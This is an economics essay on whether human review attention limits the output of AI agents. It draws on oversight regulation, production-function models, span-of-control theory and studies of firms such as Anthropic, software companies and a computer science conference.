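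The speed of the postponement is weaker evidence than it seems that governments will give up human oversight. Lawmakers' stated reason in the regulation was that late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. They postponed Article 14 without weakening its wording. The postponed duties did not yet apply to companies, and delaying them is easier than removing a protection people already rely on. A state can relax an existing protection in small steps, as Utah has done by letting AI issue certain prescriptions in supervised pilots.

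Article 22 of the GDPR has been harder to change. Europe has restricted purely automated decisions since a 1995 directive. The article is a prohibition with limited exceptions, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to change that as part of a separate package. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped it.

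Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced the article. The new version drops the general ban for most decisions that don't involve sensitive data, but keeps a right to human review. It also makes the test for human involvement more explicit. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. A British company can therefore automate more decisions than before, but it can't avoid the remaining rules by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them.

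EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks must wait until the European Parliament settles its own position. The EU postponed the AI Act's oversight rules within eight months, but the old prohibition in Article 22 still applied eleven months after the Commission proposed changing it.

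## How much output a fixed amount of attention can support

The claims manager works seven and a half hours a day and needs forty-five minutes to judge a draft, so she can get through ten. More generally, if people have H hours for review and each piece of work needs h hours, then

output ≤ H ÷ h

The number of AI agents does not appear in this formula, so beyond ten drafts a day more agents only lengthen the queue.

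The formula also implies that output can grow no faster than the growth rate of H plus the rate at which h falls. If the insurer's review hours grow by 1% a year and the time per draft falls by 5%, it can approve about 6% more claims each year. H grows slowly inside a firm, for the reasons Penrose gave, so a firm that wants to grow quickly has to reduce h. To double its output every year for ten years with the same review hours, the insurer would have to cut h from forty-five minutes to 2.6 seconds.

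Nobody can judge a claim in 2.6 seconds, but h is an average over all the drafts, including any that nobody reads. If the manager reads one draft in twenty and the agents send out the rest, h is two and a quarter minutes, even though she spends as long as before on each draft she reads.

Hiring more reviewers helps less than it seems to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, considers an organisation whose AI output grows by a constant percentage while its review capacity grows by a constant amount. Output eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the organisation starts with. If the insurer's drafts grow by 50% a year, doubling its review capacity delays that point by 1.7 years, and even a tenfold increase delays it by only 5.7. Slowing the growth of drafts to 25% a year would make the remaining time about 1.8 times as long.

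This result assumes that better tools can speed up reviewers only by a limited factor. If h kept falling by a constant percentage every year, review capacity would compound too and could keep pace with the agents. So the dispute is largely about whether h has a minimum above zero.

### Two ways to combine AI and attention

Economists usually model this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The most important number here is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose an hour of human review doubles in price relative to AI work. If σ is one, a firm uses twice as much AI for each hour of review. If σ is one half, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, because AI is a poorer replacement for the reviewer. If σ is zero, it can't replace any review with AI.

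Let H be human attention and A the amount of AI work, both set to 1 today, and give attention a weight of 10%. The constant-elasticity form is

output = [0.1 × H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.9 × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is one half, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

output = 1 ÷ (0.1/H + 0.9/A)

If attention stays at 1 while AI work grows, 0.9/A shrinks towards zero. That leaves 1 ÷ 0.1, so output can never rise more than tenfold.

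Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set this form beside the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity is exactly one. With a 10% share for attention, it is

output = H^0.1 × A^0.9

If attention stays at 1, a thousandfold increase in AI work multiplies output by 1,000^0.9, or about 500. A millionfold increase multiplies it by about 250,000, and output has no upper limit as AI work grows.

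| AI work | Output, elasticity of one half | Attention's share of income, elasticity of one half | Output, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 501 |

Income shares show why the elasticity matters so much. In a competitive market, each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output. When AI work is plentiful but replaces attention poorly, one more agent adds very little, so agents become cheap and nearly all the income goes to the people who review their work. In that case, after a thousandfold rise in AI work, a further 1% adds less than 0.01% to output. In the Cobb-Douglas case, attention's share stays at 10% however many agents there are, and a further 1% of AI work always adds about 0.9%.

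If the insurer starts at forty-five minutes per draft, an elasticity of one half means that h can never fall below four and a half minutes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, h falls to about five seconds after the thousandfold rise and can keep falling. In both cases, the insurer would produce nothing without human attention, so a company's need for some attention doesn't show that attention caps its output. If the elasticity were above one, the insurer could dismiss its reviewers and still produce output.

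Catalini and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas formula for effective labour, which is why it has no ceiling when the verifiable share stays constant.

A tenfold ceiling also requires attention to be completely fixed. Trammell and Korinek point out that when inputs are strong complements, output eventually grows at the rate of the slowest-growing input. If human attention grew by 1% a year, an economy near its ceiling would also grow by about 1% a year.

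The elasticity might not be constant either. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers and AI capacity with a Cobb-Douglas function, but adds a friction term that changes the elasticity near the point of satiation. Something similar could happen at the insurer. Reviewers could easily stop reading the drafts that are obviously right, but would find it much harder to give less attention to the rest. Early gains in output per reviewer would then be a poor guide to later ones.

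### How economists estimate the elasticity

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity between them is below one. Each task is then essential, and doing one infinitely well can't make up for doing another badly. In slides for a talk based on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of a faulty seal.

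Their formula for the effect of unlimited automation is a general version of the tenfold ceiling:

largest possible rise in output = (1 ÷ income share of the tasks not automated)^(σ/(1−σ))

If human attention is the only input that stays scarce and it now earns 10% of income, the ceiling depends on σ as follows.

| Elasticity | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times |
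| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1 billion times |
| 1 | None |

Human attention will limit the economy soon only if the elasticity is well below one. Any elasticity below one implies a ceiling on output, but a ceiling of a billion times today's output would make no practical difference.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, described earlier, gave a hundredfold rise in output when people kept a tenth of the tasks and σ was one half. This is ten times the tenfold ceiling for fixed attention because, in their model, workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which then get ten times as much labour. For human approval, everyone whose job AI took over would have to become an approver. The tenfold ceiling applies if approvers can't be found elsewhere, for example because the law requires a licence that takes ten years to earn.

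Nobody can observe the elasticity between tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from two kinds of evidence. The first is research on how easily firms replace workers with machines and other capital. They cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from one study and 0.4 to 0.5 from another, and a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3. They treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks because, when wages rise, a firm can both use more of its existing machines and automate more tasks, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another.

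The other evidence is that the share of American business income going to information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fall is consistent with companies needing other things that computers couldn't supply. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

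This evidence makes an elasticity below one likely, but leaves its exact value uncertain. The January version of the paper (Jones and Tonetti) used 0.5, and the March version used 0.3. Both cite the same review of earlier studies, the first for a typical estimate of around 0.5 and the second for an average of 0.3. If attention has a 10% share, that revision lowers the ceiling on output from tenfold to 2.7-fold. The estimates are also for capital and labour in general, and agents' work might be much easier or harder to substitute for a manager's approval.

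Jones and Tonetti find that, with an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy's work would make the economy only 18% larger. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple. Jones and Tonetti chose a third because it is roughly what people earn from work they could do remotely on a computer.

The paper also estimates that at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks but had kept improving the machines they already used. That figure depends on the elasticity and on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task was automated. Still, it suggests why better agents might do little for a company that never lets them take on more of its tasks, including approvals.

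Some tasks might never be automated. If these made up 5% of all tasks, then with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI for the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. A permanent legal requirement for human approval would limit output and growth in the same way if the approval were essential to production.

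A limit set by human attention could go unnoticed for a long time. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that automates everything and one in which people keep 3% of tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two economies are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks.

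### Objections to the weak-link model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the paper a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. In the model, new ideas raise productivity on all tasks in a predetermined pattern, but companies would in practice have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever was holding them back.

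The earlier example shows how strong those reasons could be. With an elasticity of one half and AI work at a hundred times today's level, doubling AI work again would raise output by 4%, while doubling what reviewers get through in an hour would raise it by 85%. The insurer would therefore pay far more for a tool that halved the review time per draft than for more agents. This makes a slow fall in h less likely, though wanting a better tool doesn't guarantee that anyone can build it.

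Coey also objects that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine. If the two share a task, better AI can make the person more productive at the task that limits growth. Approval often works this way, with an agent gathering the evidence and a manager deciding. Coey adds that the model can't represent AI that speeds up its own development, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey also notes that parameters fitted to the past forty years or more may change, and admits that suggesting improvements to the model is much easier than building one that includes them.

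A blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), makes a more basic objection. Its author thinks AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. The elasticity between human and automated tasks would then no longer matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. The author expects the economy to grow by at least 30% a year in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

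This claim depends on the share of tasks that people keep. If that share falls to zero, human attention can't cap output at any elasticity. But even if AI could do every task, a law that reserved approval for people would keep the share above zero. The more work such a law covered, the more it would limit output. If reserved approvals earned 1% of income instead of 10%, the ceiling on output would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold with an elasticity of one half, and from 2.7-fold to about sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.3.

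In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Deciding what to do may take much less time than checking whether someone did it properly, so how much attention a company needs depends partly on how it divides this work.

### How many agents one person can oversee

A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates, human or AI, that she can supervise. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) uses differences in managerial talent to explain why firms differ in size. The economist Luis Garicano explains in an online thread that a firm in this theory is one manager and the labour and capital she controls. A more talented manager gets more out of the same resources, so she runs a larger firm.

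A simple version of the idea is

output = manager's talent × (resources supervised)^0.8

The exponent of 0.8 is invented, but any exponent below one means that each further agent adds less output than the one before. A manager keeps adding agents until the last one just earns back its cost. With this exponent, a manager with 10% more talent would use 61% more agents. If agents became half as expensive and the price of the firm's product stayed the same, every manager would use thirty-two times as many agents and produce sixteen times as much. A manager's talent therefore limits the size of her firm at any given price of agents, but that limit rises as agents get cheaper.

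The formula doesn't explain how she would cope with thirty-two times as many agents. A model that Garicano published in 2000 does, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, review the research that grew out of it. An expert can use her knowledge any number of times, but only for as many hours as she works. Firms get round this by having less knowledgeable workers deal with routine problems and pass only the difficult ones upward. This is often called management by exception, and it gives

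span of control = manager's working time ÷ (exceptions per subordinate × time per exception)

Suppose each claims agent drafts twenty-five decisions a day and sends 5% of them to the manager. She receives an average of 1.25 drafts a day from each agent, which take her about fifty-six minutes, so she can oversee eight agents. The company now completes 200 claims a day instead of ten, with the same manager working the same hours. If each agent sent her half as many drafts, she could oversee sixteen.

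Better communication also increases the number of agents she can oversee. If agents attached the relevant evidence to every exception, and she could settle each one in fifteen minutes, she could oversee twenty-four agents. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue that cheaper communication has already let human experts handle more problems and earn far more, while making the knowledge of the workers below them less valuable.

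Companies that run AI agents need explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that one supervisor can't review every decision of a large group of agents, and calls for escalation policies of this kind. Each person can oversee fewer agents if the policy makes them stop more often.

### When AI fills the middle layers

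One person could have many more agents under them if AI agents also did the managing. Suppose the claims manager oversees eight AI managers, each of them oversees eight more, and each of those oversees eight agents that draft decisions. These three layers put 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 drafting agents under one person. Without AI managers, the same structure would need 73 human managers. Each further layer multiplies the number of drafting agents by eight, so six layers would have 262,144.

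The 512 agents draft 12,800 decisions a day and send 5% of them, or 640, to the 64 AI managers directly above them, who get ten each. To keep the number of drafts manageable, these managers can pass on only one in eight, so 80 reach the eight AI managers in the next layer. Those managers also pass on one in eight, and the claims manager gets her usual ten. Averaged over all the drafts, h has fallen to about two seconds.

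This works only if the agents recognise which of their drafts are doubtful. Suppose 128 drafts a day, or 1%, are wrong, and the agents escalate nine-tenths of those. About thirteen wrong decisions then go out each day without any manager, human or AI, having seen them. The AI managers settle 630 exceptions, and if they get 2% of those wrong, that adds about thirteen more. None of these mistakes reaches the claims manager, so she can't catch them even if she judges her own ten drafts perfectly. To catch any, she would have to spend some of her time checking a random sample of the drafts that nobody escalated.

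Instructions can also lose some of their meaning as they pass down through the layers. If each layer carried out 95% of what the layer above wanted, the drafting agents would carry out about 86% of what the claims manager wanted. The loss could be much smaller if all the agents could read her original instructions, which is easier to arrange for software than for a large human workforce.

The arrangement also assumes that AI managers can settle problems that the agents below them can't. In Garicano's theory, human managers can do this because they know more, and firms don't give everyone the same knowledge because training people is expensive. Copies of one AI model all have the same training, so a copy in a middle layer would need some other advantage, such as more time to think, access to more records or permission to approve larger payments. Without one, it couldn't settle a difficult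 claim any better than the agent that sent it, and the claim would go all the way up to the claims manager.

The span also need not be eight at every layer. Patacconi's *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* gives conditions under which managers higher up spend more time coordinating their subordinates and so oversee fewer. The span stays the same at every level only if speed is all that matters. With eight at the bottom, six in the middle and four at the top, the claims manager would have 192 drafting agents under her instead of 512.

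### The time it takes to use AI

Supervising an agent takes time away from the supervisor's own work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models this trade-off with a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between doing tasks herself and supervising AI. The paper defines an AI system's capability as the amount of work the system does per hour of supervision, which is 1 ÷ h in the throughput formula.

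Suppose a claims handler spends two hours deciding each claim and one hour on a phone call about it, so she completes two and a half claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If an agent drafts the decision and she needs forty-five minutes to judge it, she completes about 4.3. If judging the draft took more than two hours, because she had to repeat the whole investigation, she wouldn't use the agent even if it were free. If judging took no time, she would still complete only seven and a half claims a day, because the phone calls would fill her day.

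In the model, AI that does more per hour of supervision than the worker could do herself is worth using only if it also does the mix of tasks she most needs more of, which may not be what she spends most of her day on. Once AI is good enough for some mix of tasks, the range of mixes it suits widens quickly, roughly with the square root of the improvement. A system 4% above the minimum capability therefore suits a range about twice as wide as one 1% above it. Koren and colleagues suggest this could explain why people sometimes take up AI suddenly after a small improvement.

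Between that minimum and a higher threshold, the worker uses AI for only part of her time. If her job needs something the AI can't do at all, like the claims handler's phone calls, she never reaches the point of using it all day.

Each additional AI tool is also harder to justify. A tool that makes an hour of supervision more productive makes that hour more valuable, so the next tool has to produce more per hour of supervision to be worth using. Employees given ten separate agents may use only two or three, even if all ten work well.

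The model covers a single worker and leaves out managers and teams. It also assumes that an hour of supervision draws on attention and mental energy in the same way as an hour of the work it replaces, though Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. If checking an agent's work is more tiring than doing the work oneself, the number of useful review hours, H, will shrink as people hand more of their work to agents.

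## What firms that rely on AI agents report

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, the source of the figure of six agent hours for every employee hour, is the most detailed record of how much human attention AI agents take up. Wilmers and colleagues, the Anthropic employees who conducted it, think other employers may later have similar experiences, because Anthropic has rebuilt so much of its work around AI. They combined personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages, staff surveys and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and interviewed 17 employees. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

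### Hours, waiting and reading

Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, defines an agent hour as an hour that an agent spends computing or using tools in a session an employee started. If the agent splits its task among several helpers, all their hours count. Employee hours are the number of staff multiplied by forty hours a week. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports that the ratio of agent hours to employee hours in the research departments had reached nineteen to one by August 2026.

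An employee who runs ten agents for an hour adds ten agent hours, whether or not anyone uses the result. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how easily employees can add agents than of how much the agents achieve. The count excludes waits longer than thirty minutes but may include shorter idle periods.

Agents spend about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees, reading 250 words a minute, would need to get through everything their agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein 2026) gives the results for four groups.

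| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers who spent all their working hours reading would get through less than a tenth of what their agents write. Even if they read for all 168 hours of the week, they would get through only about 40%. Most of this text evidently goes unread, and much of it, such as an agent's notes on which files it has opened, probably doesn't need to be read. The marketing figure is more informative about attention, because marketing staff could read everything their agents write, but it would take almost a third of their week.

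Employees have responded by spending more effort on organising their agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It includes writing instructions for agents, setting one agent to review another and building dashboards that show what all the agents are doing. An automated classifier categorised the sessions from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, but the figure is a share of sessions, which may last anywhere from two minutes to a whole day.

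People spend some of their attention working out which agent needs it most. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests. If it sorts them well, people have more time for the important ones.

The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company tripled in size over that year, which would have meant more meetings anyway, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 16% rise even among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which people have to discuss with each other. If they are right, agents have increased the need for people to decide what to do as well as to check the agents' work.

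### What an idle agent costs

Waiting time is the most striking of these measurements, but it is probably the weakest evidence that attention limits output. Suppose each of the claims manager's agents works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of her time before starting its next step.

| Agents open | Share of her time in use | Share of each agent's time spent waiting | Steps completed per hour |
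|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 4 |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 12 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 12 |
| 30 | 100% | 93% | 12 |

Three agents keep her fully busy. Opening seven more raises the waiting time to 80% without getting any more done. Her attention limits output in this example, but the waiting time depends mostly on how many agents she chose to open.

The figure would also be 80% if she ran one agent and took forty minutes to answer it because she was at lunch. She has little reason to hurry back, because an idle agent uses hardly any computing power, whereas an idle employee still draws a salary. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

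A better test is whether employees get more done. Dominguez lists the changes per employee since December 2025. Engineers' commits (saved changes to code) rose to 5.1 times their earlier level, data scientists' queries and legal staff's contracts to 3.1 times, salespeople's deals to 1.7 times and recruiters' hires to 1.4 times. Deals and hires may have risen least because they depend on how quickly customers and job candidates decide, but contracts also need the other side's agreement, and they rose more.

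Engineers' working hours can't have risen fivefold since December, so unless their commits have become smaller, each one now gets about a fifth as much human time. In the throughput formula, h has fallen by about 80%, which has raised output. However, Dominguez trusts the commit figure least of all, and the report itself warns that more code "does not necessarily mean better code or business impact", according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

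### Engineers who adopted agents and engineers who did not

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly over the same months, which could have raised output even without agents. So Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method controls for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected everyone in the same month, such as a deadline or a new product.

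Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents. To see whether quality fell, Wilmers and colleagues compared the code each engineer produced with agents to code the same engineer wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds at the same rate. This is the study's best evidence that engineers can give each change less attention without an obvious loss of quality.

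This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer about to start a project with a lot of routine code has a good reason to begin using an agent that month, but would have added more code anyway. Second, engineers choose which tasks to hand over, so agents may get the easier ones.

The study measured quality by whether code was deleted within 90 days, which depends on somebody noticing a fault. Tests and users catch many bugs in that time, but a security hole in code that nobody has read could remain for years. The equal deletion rates are therefore much more reassuring about ordinary mistakes than about rare, serious ones.

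Anthropic sells the agents in question. Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing, Bot Mutiny reports. The bottleneck finding suits a seller of agents because it implies that agents could do more if customers let them. Outsiders can't check the numbers because the company did not release the underlying data. Anthropic's employees are also unusual customers. One described constant pressure "to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

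Anthropic's hiring is harder to dismiss as evidence. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and its managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work alone than for technical knowledge. A company short of people to write code would hire beginners, so this pattern fits a shortage of people who can direct and judge agents' work. The simpler explanation that agents now do the work juniors used to do fits equally well. In either case, Anthropic is training fewer of the people it will later need as reviewers, which Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop.

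The company also increased its supply of attention by tripling its staff within a year. Penrose's firm with ten experienced managers could have grown by only 20%.

### Faster progress despite the bottleneck

Anthropic's main work, developing better models, has sped up, although a serious shortage of attention might be expected to slow it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

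METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on an index that combines many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

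METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that might help its competitors.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

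1. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the pace depends on the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes between four and nine times as much labour.
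3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to her guess. But the calculation depends on the assumed elasticity of one. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace at which methods improve.

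If Cotra is about right, people at Anthropic now spend roughly a tenth as much time on each unit of research as they used to. People can still be a company's scarcest input even if they constrain it much less than they did a year earlier.

METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace. It did not estimate how fast the company would have moved if its agents had never had to wait for human attention. If that would have made Anthropic four times as fast as before, then the company doubled its pace but still moved at only half its potential speed because of the waiting.

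AI research is also an unusually favourable case. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. Researchers can often tell from test scores whether a new training method worked, while an insurer has no test score to show whether it was right to refuse a claim. Catalini and colleagues would expect human checking to matter least for tasks whose results are this easy to check, as they often are in AI research.

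### What a person adds to each instruction

Some people can direct far more work with an hour of attention than others. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people inside and outside the software industry used Anthropic's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each instruction.

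The agent did more for people who knew the subject. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. Sessions with experts were also about twice as likely to end in verifiable success, such as code that passed its tests. Expertise meant knowledge of the problem rather than of programming, so an accountant who had never written code counted as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce.

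More output doesn't necessarily mean more value, and an AI model rated both the expertise and most of the success. But the difference in success remained when the researchers compared people doing the same kind of work on tasks of similar value. Most of the difference was between novices and people with moderate knowledge. A company short of human attention might therefore gain a lot by having employees direct agents only in fields they know reasonably well, which would be quicker than training more experts.

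### Software companies elsewhere

The strongest evidence that human review holds back output comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers. The records cover every stage from writing code to finishing a project, from January 2021 to March 2026. The paper compares changes in output at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it.

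Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tasks and projects rose only slightly, and the increase could easily have been due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12% in output. The predicted time per task did not change, so firms weren't simply taking on bigger tasks.

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This looks like the factory rule, in which a faster first stage feeds a second stage that can't keep up. But reviewers also found more to object to, so the constraint was partly the quality of the work and not only the number of reviewers. If agents had written better code, the same reviewers could have approved more of it.

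The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests per developer, as its technology chief had demanded, but people reviewed a smaller share of them. Human review would probably have slowed the company down if reviewers had kept to their old standard. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers seem to have done more of their usual work, and output hardly rose.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced coding agents in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four months studied. Merged changes have already passed any review the team requires, so the need for approval did not cancel out the gain. Savelieva warns that the number of merged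 changes is not the same as the value they deliver. Adoption seems to have been limited by how much contact engineers had with existing users, because they mostly began using the agents after people they knew had done so.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Slow reviews could explain why much of the code never became a release, but not why people didn't download more of the software that was released. Users also have limited attention, and a company gains little from approving software faster if its customers don't want more of it.

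### Companies that have to reorganise first

Employers outside the software industry describe other obstacles. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 companies that use its models. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

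Reorganising takes managers' time, as Penrose would have predicted, because someone has to decide who does what once an agent takes over part of a job. But managers do most of this work only once for each change, however much the firm then produces, so it would delay the gains from agents without limiting their size. An insurer, for example, might spend a year redesigning its claims department around agents and then handle any number of claims in the new way.

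Employees' cooperation can also be scarce. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reports from the same research that workers can feel watched when their leaders push AI. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so the interviews leave out firms that decided against using its models, including any that did so because they had nobody to supervise an agent.

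### Researchers and the conferences that judge them

A randomised trial avoids the problem that keen users adopt AI first. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them free access for two months and compared them with a control group. After six months, those given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

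Human approval can't explain this result, because researchers can post papers online without a journal's permission. The extra projects may have needed more than six months. Researchers still had to interpret their findings and write them up, and those who started more projects had less time to finish each one. A modest effect on papers would also have been hard to detect, because free access changed behaviour only a little. Among those who received it, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

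Where researchers do need approval, there are clearly too few reviewers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions. The same number of reviewers would have had less than half as much time for each paper.

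The program committee had already changed its submission rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it wrote that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

The cap on submissions directly limits the demands on reviewers' time. The video requires an author to spend time on every paper. An AI system can write a hundred papers in a week, but an author who has to explain each one on camera will submit only those worth the trouble. Public names also put the author's reputation at risk. All three rules shift some of the work of judging a paper from the reviewers back to the person who submitted it. An insurer could do something similar by requiring whoever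 runs an agent to vouch for each draft before it reaches the claims manager.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) explains why reviewers used to need less protection. A polished paper took months, so few people bothered to write one about a worthless idea, and reviewers could treat good writing as a sign of careful work. Now one author can generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. In the long run, he expects AI to both write and review papers, and thinks researchers should plan for that now. STOC's new rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI, but do not go that far.

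## Whether machines can take over the approving

A person can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

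In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority depends on information. A superior who has studied a proposal can overrule it if she prefers something else. If she hasn't studied it, she does best to accept it, because anything she chose blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority. A superior who oversees too many activities can study only a few proposals, so she keeps formal authority over all of them but approves many she would have rejected if she had known more.

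Suppose the claims manager judges fifty drafts a week properly and signs the rest unread. Compared with judging every draft properly, the result is

result = share judged + share signed unread × quality of the agents' decisions

Quality is 90% if the agents' decisions are worth 90% as much to the company, on average, as hers would have been.

| Drafts a week | Share she judges | Result if quality is 90% | Result if quality is 99% |
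|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 20% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 90.2% | 99.02% |

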